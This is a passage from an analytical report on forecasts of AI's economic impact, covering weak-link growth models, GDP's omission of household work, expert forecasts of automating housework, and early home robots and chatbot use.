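| Half of all paid labour (a third) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of the economy | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a 19 percent gain from automating half of the economy's inputs, which matches an elasticity of substitution of 0.2. The choice of elasticity matters as much as the choice of tasks.

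Jones and Tonetti set σ at a low value, 0.3, for two reasons. First, most studies of how easily machines replace workers in general find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ should be lower than those figures because they also reflect firms' freedom to hand more tasks to machines. Second, if computing easily replaced other inputs, its share of income should have grown as its price collapsed. Instead, the share rose to 4.3 percent around 2000 and then fell to 3 percent.

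The formula assumes that workers whose tasks are automated do not move to the remaining tasks, so it leaves out an important source of gains. In the example with shirts and concerts, most of the first gain came from such a move. If half of all workers became free to do the other half's tasks, output would rise by more than the table shows.

### Freezing the machines in 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation contributed to past growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They divide it into two parts:

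productivity growth = baseline + (machines' share of income × machines' lead)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and improvements unrelated to particular tasks. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people. For American private business since 1950, the baseline was at most −0.1 percent a year and the lead was at least 3.6 points. Machines and other capital earned 35 percent of income on average. Adding the baseline to the lead weighted by that share gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent growth a year, matching the official statistics.

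If firms had automated none of the tasks that people still did in 1950, but the machines they already used had kept improving, productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower. Those machines would have produced ever more of the same things, and their share of income would have shrunk almost to nothing, so their improvement would have added little to overall growth.

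The 87 percent depends on ChatGPT's estimates of when machines took over each task. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated them in different decades. By its estimates, the automated share of private business tasks rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If the true pace was half as fast, the minimum lead of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data no longer show that automation contributed much. The elasticity matters less. With an elasticity of 0.1, the lost growth is at least 57 percent. With 0.5, it is 134 percent, which would mean that productivity fell.

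### Slow acceleration or an explosion

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti use a model in which automation speeds up research as well as production. New ideas improve the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model at two speeds.

If machines keep improving as fast as they have in private business as a whole, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been with steady growth. If all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6 percent by 2040 and incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the model no longer describes a real economy at that point. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, incomes stay finite even with this faster improvement, and growth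 eventually falls to the slow rate at which people themselves improve.

The model explodes when a number Φ is greater than one. Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself, and Jones and Tonetti give an approximation:

Φ ≈ [people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)] / growth of total output

The automation rate is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. In private business it is 1.7 percent, people improve by 0.5 percent and total output grows by 3 percent, so Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1. In the computer industry the automation rate is about 4 percent and Φ is about 2. Changing the elasticity to 0.5 in the private business calculation raises Φ to 1.3, though a full recalculation would change other numbers too. The supposedly cautious forecast is therefore close to one of explosive growth.

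The forecasts have also changed. A January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper put incomes in 2060 at 19 percent above trend, compared with 13 percent in March. Jones's May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show a gain of 15 percent, with growth in the fast version reaching 13 percent a year by 2040 instead of 9.6. The revisions change the speed, but growth still accelerates and weak links still hold it back for decades.

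### Objections to the weak-link forecasts

In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that inventors have strong reasons to work on whatever is holding output back, since anyone who speeds up the last slow task can make a fortune.

The seven cases give this objection mixed support. No-iron fabrics removed one of the slowest parts of washing day. Japan's subsidies for nursing robots had an equally clear target, but people still did the lifting and washing, probably because handling a frail person is harder than caring for clothes.

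Coey also argues that AI may act as extra workers rather than as another machine. If firms can create digital workers by buying more computing power, slow human labour no longer limits the tasks those workers can do. Third, he objects that AI may change the numbers Jones and Tonetti take from history. For example, AI may make new ideas easier to find by helping scientists combine earlier discoveries. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

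Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built a model in which research in one field raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these effects together are stronger than the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research tasks in other fields makes growth explode within six years.

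Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, and their result shows that not every field has to be highly automated at the start. The two sides disagree about whether automation will advance that fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points to another assumption in such models, that any number of researchers can usefully work at once. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so a million AI researchers might be much less than a thousand times as useful as a thousand of them.

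### Work the economy can do without

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because he expects robots to be able to do most human work by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti think that for several decades people will still run kindergarten classes and help dementia patients through the night. Bayesian Investor replies that this may be true of some such tasks but would not slow growth, because the economy can expand without them.

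Pascual Restrepo makes this distinction precise in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He calls work a bottleneck if growth cannot continue without more of it. As the rest of the economy expands, an extra hour of such work becomes more and more valuable, so firms will eventually automate it if machines can do it. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing even if the amount of it stays fixed. In Restrepo's model, machines can do any work given enough computing power. They take over all bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work because using computers for it is not worthwhile.

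Live music, such as a string quartet's, limits growth as in Baumol's account if people insist on more concerts as they get richer. If they are content with the same number of concerts and more of everything else, the economy can grow explosively while musicians go on playing as they do now.

Friendship, bedtime stories and religious services could therefore stay much as they are without slowing economic growth. This weakens any argument for slow growth based on the stability of daily life. Likewise, a growth explosion in Restrepo's model would not necessarily change how people spend an evening with friends.

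*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last bottleneck will be people checking what AI has done. Even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the remaining 1 percent of human oversight would prevent explosive growth. That may be right, but output could still rise greatly before reaching that limit. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that if tasks that now earn 99 percent of income became unlimited, output would rise by a factor of about 7 with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, and by a factor of 100 with an elasticity of 0.5.

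### Whether diffusion sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slower process in which people and organisations change how they work. A model can pass the bar exam long before anyone has built a reliable legal product, and law firms and courts then have to decide how to use that product. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, regulators and managers add further delay.

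The cases also show that counting users can overstate diffusion. In a 2024 survey, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Similarly, nearly all of the Tennessee pupils tried the AI tutor, but most used it little.

Critics reply that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can help with its own adoption. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records and explain to staff how to use it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project added in 2025 that workers can open a chatbot without waiting for their employers. These are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. They are weaker where adoption requires a change in the law, a licence or customers' trust, because an AI system cannot provide these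 itself.

Syverson's comparison of American industries gives some early evidence on how AI use relates to productivity growth. In 2025, AI use was highest in information, finance and professional services and lowest in mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants. Industries that used more AI tended to contribute more to the rise in productivity growth after 2019, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. It is more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity growth sped up a lot despite little AI use, but Syverson warns against dropping an industry simply because it doesn't fit.

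These data do not yet favour either side. AI has spread first where people already worked on computers, which both sides would predict. A firm also counts as a user whether it has reorganised around AI or only uses a chatbot to write letters. To test the critics' claim, researchers could compare how long similar firms took to reorganise with and without AI's help.

Home working only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. As they would expect, offices took decades to make much use of the tools for it, but then they switched within a few months. Institutions can delay a change for a long time, and it can still happen quickly once it starts.

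### Work that GDP leaves out

Most of these models describe the paid economy. GDP includes restaurant meals and cleaners' wages but not unpaid cooking and cleaning at home. Jones and Tonetti's main data cover only private business, so they also leave out state schools. Yet in 2005 Americans spent almost as many hours on home production as on paid work.

A large gain at home can therefore barely show up in GDP. Suppose a robot costs $600 a year and does 20 hours of housework a week. At $15 an hour, a family would have to pay $15,600 a year for the same work, but GDP records only the $600. If the family spends the extra time resting, nothing else changes in the accounts. If they take paid jobs, their wages appear as growth, but the accounts don't show that the robot made it possible. GDP also leaves out what free chatbots save people at home.

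Stagnation at home is equally hard to see. GDP per person in the United States roughly doubled between the mid-1920s and 1965, while the hours housewives spent on housework hardly changed. GDP also rises or falls when work merely moves between home and market. It rises when a family buys ready meals instead of cooking, even if they eat no better, and falls when a family dismisses its maid and does the work itself, even if the house is just as clean.

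Ramey's household model uses the same kind of elasticity as the weak-link formula, but she estimates it at about 0.8 for appliances and time, well above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks in the paid economy. The two numbers describe different choices, so the forecast for firms does not automatically apply to homes.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has estimated that including household production would have raised GDP by more than a third in 1965 and by about a quarter in 2010. But the estimate mostly multiplies hours of housework by a housekeeper's wage, so a family that washes ten times as many clothes in the same time appears no more productive. Britain's statistical office has tried to avoid this problem by counting what households produce, such as meals and clean laundry.

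## What the cases imply for forecasts of AI in daily life

Most forecasts of AI in the home are too vague to check, but a few include percentages and dates. Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *The future(s) of unpaid work*, asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much of the time people spend on unpaid domestic work could be automated. On average, the experts said 27 percent within five years and 39 percent within ten. They answered between September 2020 and June 2021, so the five-year period has ended and the ten-year period will end in 2030 or 2031.

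### How the experts made the forecast

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer alone, see a summary of everyone's answers and can then revise their own. They approached 285 people in universities, corporate research and business, aiming for similar numbers of women and men. For each of 17 tasks, the experts who took part saw how much time women and men spent on it and chose a percentage from 0 to 100. Those with the highest and lowest answers explained them in writing for the others to read.

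In the last round, 57 of the 65 experts changed at least one answer, but they still disagreed widely. The most pessimistic expert thought that within ten years machines could take over an average of 9 percent of the time spent on each task, and the most optimistic thought 72 percent. As a group, the experts thought machines could take over more of the time spent on housework (44 percent) than on care (28 percent). Grocery shopping had the highest estimate, at 59 percent, and the physical care of children had the lowest, at 21 percent.

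British experts' ten-year estimates averaged 42 percent and Japanese experts' averaged 36 percent. Men were more optimistic than women in Britain but less optimistic in Japan. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men in expert jobs do little housework and so saw little demand for expensive machines. Only 52 percent of Japanese men aged 20 to 59 reported doing any domestic work, compared with 88 percent in Britain. The explanation is a reasonable guess, but splitting 65 experts by sex and country leaves only about 16 in each group.

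The experts were asked to consider only what would be technically possible, but many considered more than that. Most of their explanations for the low figures on care were about whether families would accept a machine, so the 28 percent figure is partly a forecast of what people will want.

In a companion survey, according to Nihon University, 24,727 people in Japan and 11,695 in Britain said whether they would consider using automation for each task. Those who would were then asked if they would still use it at the lowest price the experts had estimated. The researchers multiplied the share of willing households by the experts' percentage. If machines could do 40 percent of a task and half of households wanted them, the forecast would be 20 percent. This is more realistic than assuming that everyone will buy the machine, but it counts some reluctance twice, because the experts had already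 allowed for it. The answers may also overstate demand, because people were judging machines that nobody has seen.

Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues (2023), in *The future of unpaid work*, arrived at a higher figure, 50 to 60 percent of all unpaid work. They matched each household task to similar paid jobs and used published estimates of how likely those jobs were to be automated. They estimated that automation could save a Japanese woman aged 20 to 59 up to 3.5 hours on a weekday and a Japanese man one hour. But a 60 percent chance that machines can replace cleaners is different from a forecast that machines will do 60 percent of the cleaning. Hertog and colleagues present their figures as the potential for automation, and say that adoption will depend at least as much on values and norms as on the technology.

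### From 47 minutes to seven

In 2025 Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 1.99 hours a day on household activities, or about 119 minutes. If machines could do 39 percent of that, they could save 47 minutes. People would save all of it only if every home had the machines and nobody used them to get more housework done. A fuller calculation is

minutes saved = *T* × *a* × *h* × (1 − *r*),

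where *T* is the time people spend now, *a* the share that machines could do, *h* the share of homes that adopt them, and *r* the share of the saving that goes into higher standards. Suppose that 30 percent of homes adopt the machines and that half of the saving goes into higher standards. Then the average person saves 119 × 0.39 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about seven minutes a day.

The 30 percent and the half are round numbers chosen for illustration. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row:

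| Assumption | Minutes saved per person per day |
|---|---|
| 39% automatable, 30% of homes, half to higher standards | 7 |
| Only 9% automatable (the most pessimistic expert) | 2 |
| 72% automatable (the most optimistic expert) | 13 |
| 10% of homes adopt | 2 |
| 80% of homes adopt | 19 |
| All of the saving goes into higher standards | 0 |
| None of it does | 14 |
| 72% automatable, 80% of homes, none to higher standards | 69 |

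Adoption by 30 percent of homes within ten years would be fairly fast. At the average pace of home computers between 1984 and 2003, going from 8 to 30 percent would take about eight years. The figure for higher standards is the hardest to choose. For laundry, it was close to 100 percent for forty years.

The calculation also leaves out the work that machines create. If each person in a home with a robot spent ten minutes a day charging it, clearing the floor for it and checking what it had done, the average saving would fall from seven minutes to four. The 39 percent figure is a rough fit because it includes care and shopping, which the American category excludes. Using the experts' 44 percent estimate for housework alone would raise the saving to eight minutes.

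A fall of seven minutes would bring time spent on household activities down to 1.87 hours a day, still more than in 2003. Time spent on cooking rose by 11 minutes between 2003 and 2025, so a change in habits could easily hide the machines' whole effect. Robot vacuum cleaners may already be an example. Hertog and colleagues report that companies sold 18.6 million household robots worldwide in 2019, but the time Americans spent on cleaning, laundry and similar housework fell by only three minutes between 2003 and 2025.

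National averages will therefore not show in 2031 whether the experts were right. The experts forecast what machines could do, and they were told to count any use of AI as automation, so even a shopping website that suggests the usual groceries might qualify. A fair check would measure, for each of the 17 tasks, how much a machine on sale can do without help and how long the same households spend on the task before and after buying the machine.

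### Robots in homes by late 2026

In July 2026 the start-up Tau Robotics began offering robot cleaning in San Francisco at $30 an hour, in a trial open to 1,000 households. According to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026), the robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the rubbish, and each costs $50,000 to make. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that the company usually sends two to a home. A person at a central location operates each robot and decides when to let it do a task by itself. Ken Goldberg, an engineer at Berkeley, doubts that such machines can do a useful job of cleaning a house, because robots still find it difficult even to pick things up off the floor.

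A remotely operated robot saves the customer time, just as a hired cleaner does, but someone still has to work for every hour it cleans. If the $30 covers both robots, it leaves at most $15 an hour for each operator before the cost of the machines, so the trial price may be well below the cost of running the service.

1X is selling a humanoid robot called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026) reported in July, in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, that NEO was due in American homes by the end of 2026 and that operators would steer it at first, which raises privacy concerns. Its hands can sense touch and control their grip, but Vargas (2026) notes in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

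The subscription costs about $16 a day. If NEO could do 39 percent of the housework, a couple would save 47 minutes each a day and pay about $11 for every hour saved. If they used half of that time to keep the house cleaner, they would pay $21 for each hour still saved. Many families would accept either price, so the robot's abilities may limit its sales more than its price does.

A Chinese robot, the SeeLight S1, seems to need less human help. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes it responding to a spoken request for breakfast by fetching bread, heating fried chicken in a microwave and serving the meal in under eight minutes. The demonstration took place in a model apartment in Wuhan. *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验* (武, 2026) reports that the robot could do seven tasks by itself, including washing dishes and folding clothes, and that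 just heating food involved more than ten steps, each of which took over a thousand rounds of training. Eight minutes is slow for a microwaved breakfast, but that matters little if the family can do other things in the meantime.

The first 100 of these robots were in household testing by June. *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (China Daily, 2026) describes plans to lend another 100 to families for free from the third quarter of the year. A company video shows the robot cooking tomatoes and eggs and cleaning a toilet, which goes well beyond the seven tasks. In the company's own survey, people considered 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $7,400 to $14,800) an acceptable price. Another Chinese maker rents out a household robot for about $446 a month, according to *Renting robots, by the month* (廖, 2026).

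The Wuhan project's manager expects such robots to reach ordinary homes in three to five years, but he has a product to sell, as Edison did with his school films. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes the founder of another robot company, who estimated that about 20,000 humanoid robots were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were really working. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment.

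### Software that shops and writes

A personal agent, a program that can order groceries or answer e-mail for its owner, could spread much faster than a robot because it does no physical work. But it could also save less time. Americans spent about 41 minutes a day on shopping and services in 2025, including travel. Even if agents could do 59 percent of this, the experts' figure for groceries, they would save less than four minutes a day under the same assumptions about adoption and standards.

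AI agents may save even less time on e-mail. If they make messages easier to write, people will probably receive more of them, and somebody has to decide which ones matter. Since 2003, faster ways to write have not reduced the time Americans spend on calls and messages.

The most detailed evidence on software at home is the study of ChatGPT and web browsing by Blank and colleagues. It covers more than 200,000 households, but its main results come from the about 43,000 that the researchers could compare between 2022 and 2024. By the end of 2024, 16 percent of households had used ChatGPT on a home computer. The share was 24 percent in the youngest of three age groups and 11 percent in the oldest.

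To predict which households would adopt ChatGPT, the researchers used a language model to list five main activities for each of about 160,000 websites and judge which of those activities ChatGPT could help with. They then measured the share of each household's 2021 browsing time spent on sites where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five. ChatGPT was not yet available in 2021, so it could not have influenced which sites people chose. Finally, the researchers compared households of similar age and income in the same city.

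Households that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by 2024, and their leisure browsing grew by about 4 percent more. The study attributes all of that extra growth to the two or three additional adopters in every hundred households, which is how it estimates that ChatGPT multiplied adopters' leisure browsing by four and a half.

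This method magnifies errors. If people who used a lot of educational websites in 2021 had some other reason to play slightly more games in 2024, the calculation would turn that small difference into a huge apparent effect of ChatGPT. The browsing of high-scoring and low-scoring households did not diverge in the year before the release, which is reassuring. But the estimate is very imprecise, and the true multiple could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 18. The finding that time on productive tasks did not change is just as imprecise, since the data would also fit that time falling by more than half or more than doubling.

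Browsing records also suggest that people used ChatGPT for practical purposes. In the half-hours when someone in a household opened it, the household spent 80 percent of its browsing time on productive sites, 25 percentage points more than similar households that never used it.

Blank and colleagues inferred the gain in efficiency from how people divide their time online. When rain keeps people indoors, both leisure and productive browsing increase, but productive browsing increases less. Based on that pattern and the growth in their leisure browsing, ChatGPT adopters should have nearly tripled their productive browsing. It stayed flat, which the researchers take to mean that ChatGPT let people finish the same tasks sooner. The gap implies an efficiency gain of 176 percent. If ChatGPT also improves leisure, the estimated gain falls to 76 percent under their preferred assumptions and about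 1 percent under their least favourable ones.

Even the preferred range is easy to misread, because it gives "scaled" gains, which measure how far productive browsing fell below the model's prediction. In the model, people respond to faster tasks partly by doing more of them, so the tasks must have sped up by much more than the shortfall. With the paper's middle value for that response, its formula implies that ChatGPT made productive tasks between 33 and 520 times as efficient. An average gain that large is not believable, so either the estimated rise in leisure browsing is too large or the model is wrong.

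The direction of the result is more credible than its size. Total browsing rose about three and a half times among adopters, and the extra hours must have come from phones or offline activities, which the records don't cover. The study's most useful finding for the worked forecast is that adopters, like housewives with washing machines, did not clearly spend less time on the tasks the tool helped with.

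### A machine that replaces the operator

Household appliances may be a poor guide to AI because they still needed an operator, and some of the time they saved only made up for lost servants. A capable robot could sort, load and fold the laundry by itself, and very few families still have a servant to lose. Extra washing would use electricity and cause wear but take none of the family's time. On this argument, higher standards should absorb almost none of the time saved, and the forecast should be 14 minutes or more instead of seven.

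But servants could also sort and fold. In the 1920s diaries, households with servants did about 20 more hours of housework a week in total, while the wives did only two to five hours less. The servants therefore did roughly 22 to 25 hours, and only 10 to 20 percent of that replaced the wife's own work. If families used robots in the same way, the seven minutes would shrink to between one and three. This is a very rough guide because it compares prosperous city families with farms.

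The early customers of Tau Robotics could fit either argument. The company's chief executive told a San Francisco television station that many of them had seldom or never used a cleaner before. The robots may be doing work these customers used to do themselves, or cleaning things that nobody used to clean.

A family with a maid had a limited number of paid hours, and many chose to spend them on a more elaborate household. The makers of the Wuhan robot say it runs for eight hours on one charge. A machine like that could do the extra cleaning and then the chores the family still does. The servant evidence is therefore a better guide to robots people hire for a few hours a week than to robots they own.

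Some housework would remain even then. People who enjoy cooking may keep doing it, and parents may not want a machine to put their children to bed.

For now, household robots are more like appliances than they look. Tau's robots and NEO still need an operator, who now works in an office instead of the customer's home. The analogy will weaken when robots can finish a whole task, such as a week's laundry, in an untidy home without a human operator.

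### How far each case should move a forecast

The normal pace of change in daily life is a good starting point for a forecast. In American time diaries since 2003, about 20 minutes of the average day shifted between activities per decade. Even between 1965 and 1975, when housework fell fastest, Ramey's figures for the whole population, including children, fell by only 14 minutes a day. A fall of 47 minutes for everybody within ten years would be more than three times as large.

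The housework case should change the forecast most, because the new machines do the same jobs as the old ones. It is a good reason to cut the experts' forecast of time saved from 47 minutes to about seven, though anything from one to 20 minutes is quite possible. If robots that need no operator go on sale for the price of a cheap car, forecasters should reverse most of that cut, and savings of 40 minutes or more become plausible.

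The best starting forecast for childcare is that AI will save parents no time, since those competing to get their children into college will probably spend any freed time on that competition. The experts' estimate of 28 percent for care is a poor guide to how long parents will spend with their children.

Working hours have fallen slowly but steadily as productivity has grown. If hours keep responding to productivity as Boppart and Krusell estimate, ten years of productivity growth at 2 percent a year would shorten a 40-hour week to 38.2 hours. If AI doubled that growth rate, the week would shorten to 36.5 hours. A three-day week within ten years would require either a change in the law or much faster growth, which the weak-link models allow only in their extreme versions.

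AI tutors have raised scores mainly where teachers set the work, so forecasters should expect schools to change slowly, with lessons changing before timetables, subjects and year groups. They should give very little weight to the stability of sleep, because it is partly biological. The internet changed how couples meet but not how many friends people have. AI companions could likewise change whom people turn to without changing how many people they know.

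The shift to home working shows that narrow forecast ranges can miss abrupt changes. The seven cases changed abruptly at least five times after 1900: in the working week after 1913, women's housework after 1965, childcare in the late 1990s, dating after 1995 and office work in 2020. Seven cases over about twelve decades give 84 chances for such a change, or a rate of about 6 percent per case per decade. The true rate is probably higher, because the cases were chosen for their stability and the early records are patchy.

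A reasonable guess is that each of the seven activities has a one in ten chance of changing abruptly in the next ten years. If the seven were independent, the chance that at least one changes abruptly in that time would be about one in two, even if AI proves no more disruptive than earlier technologies.
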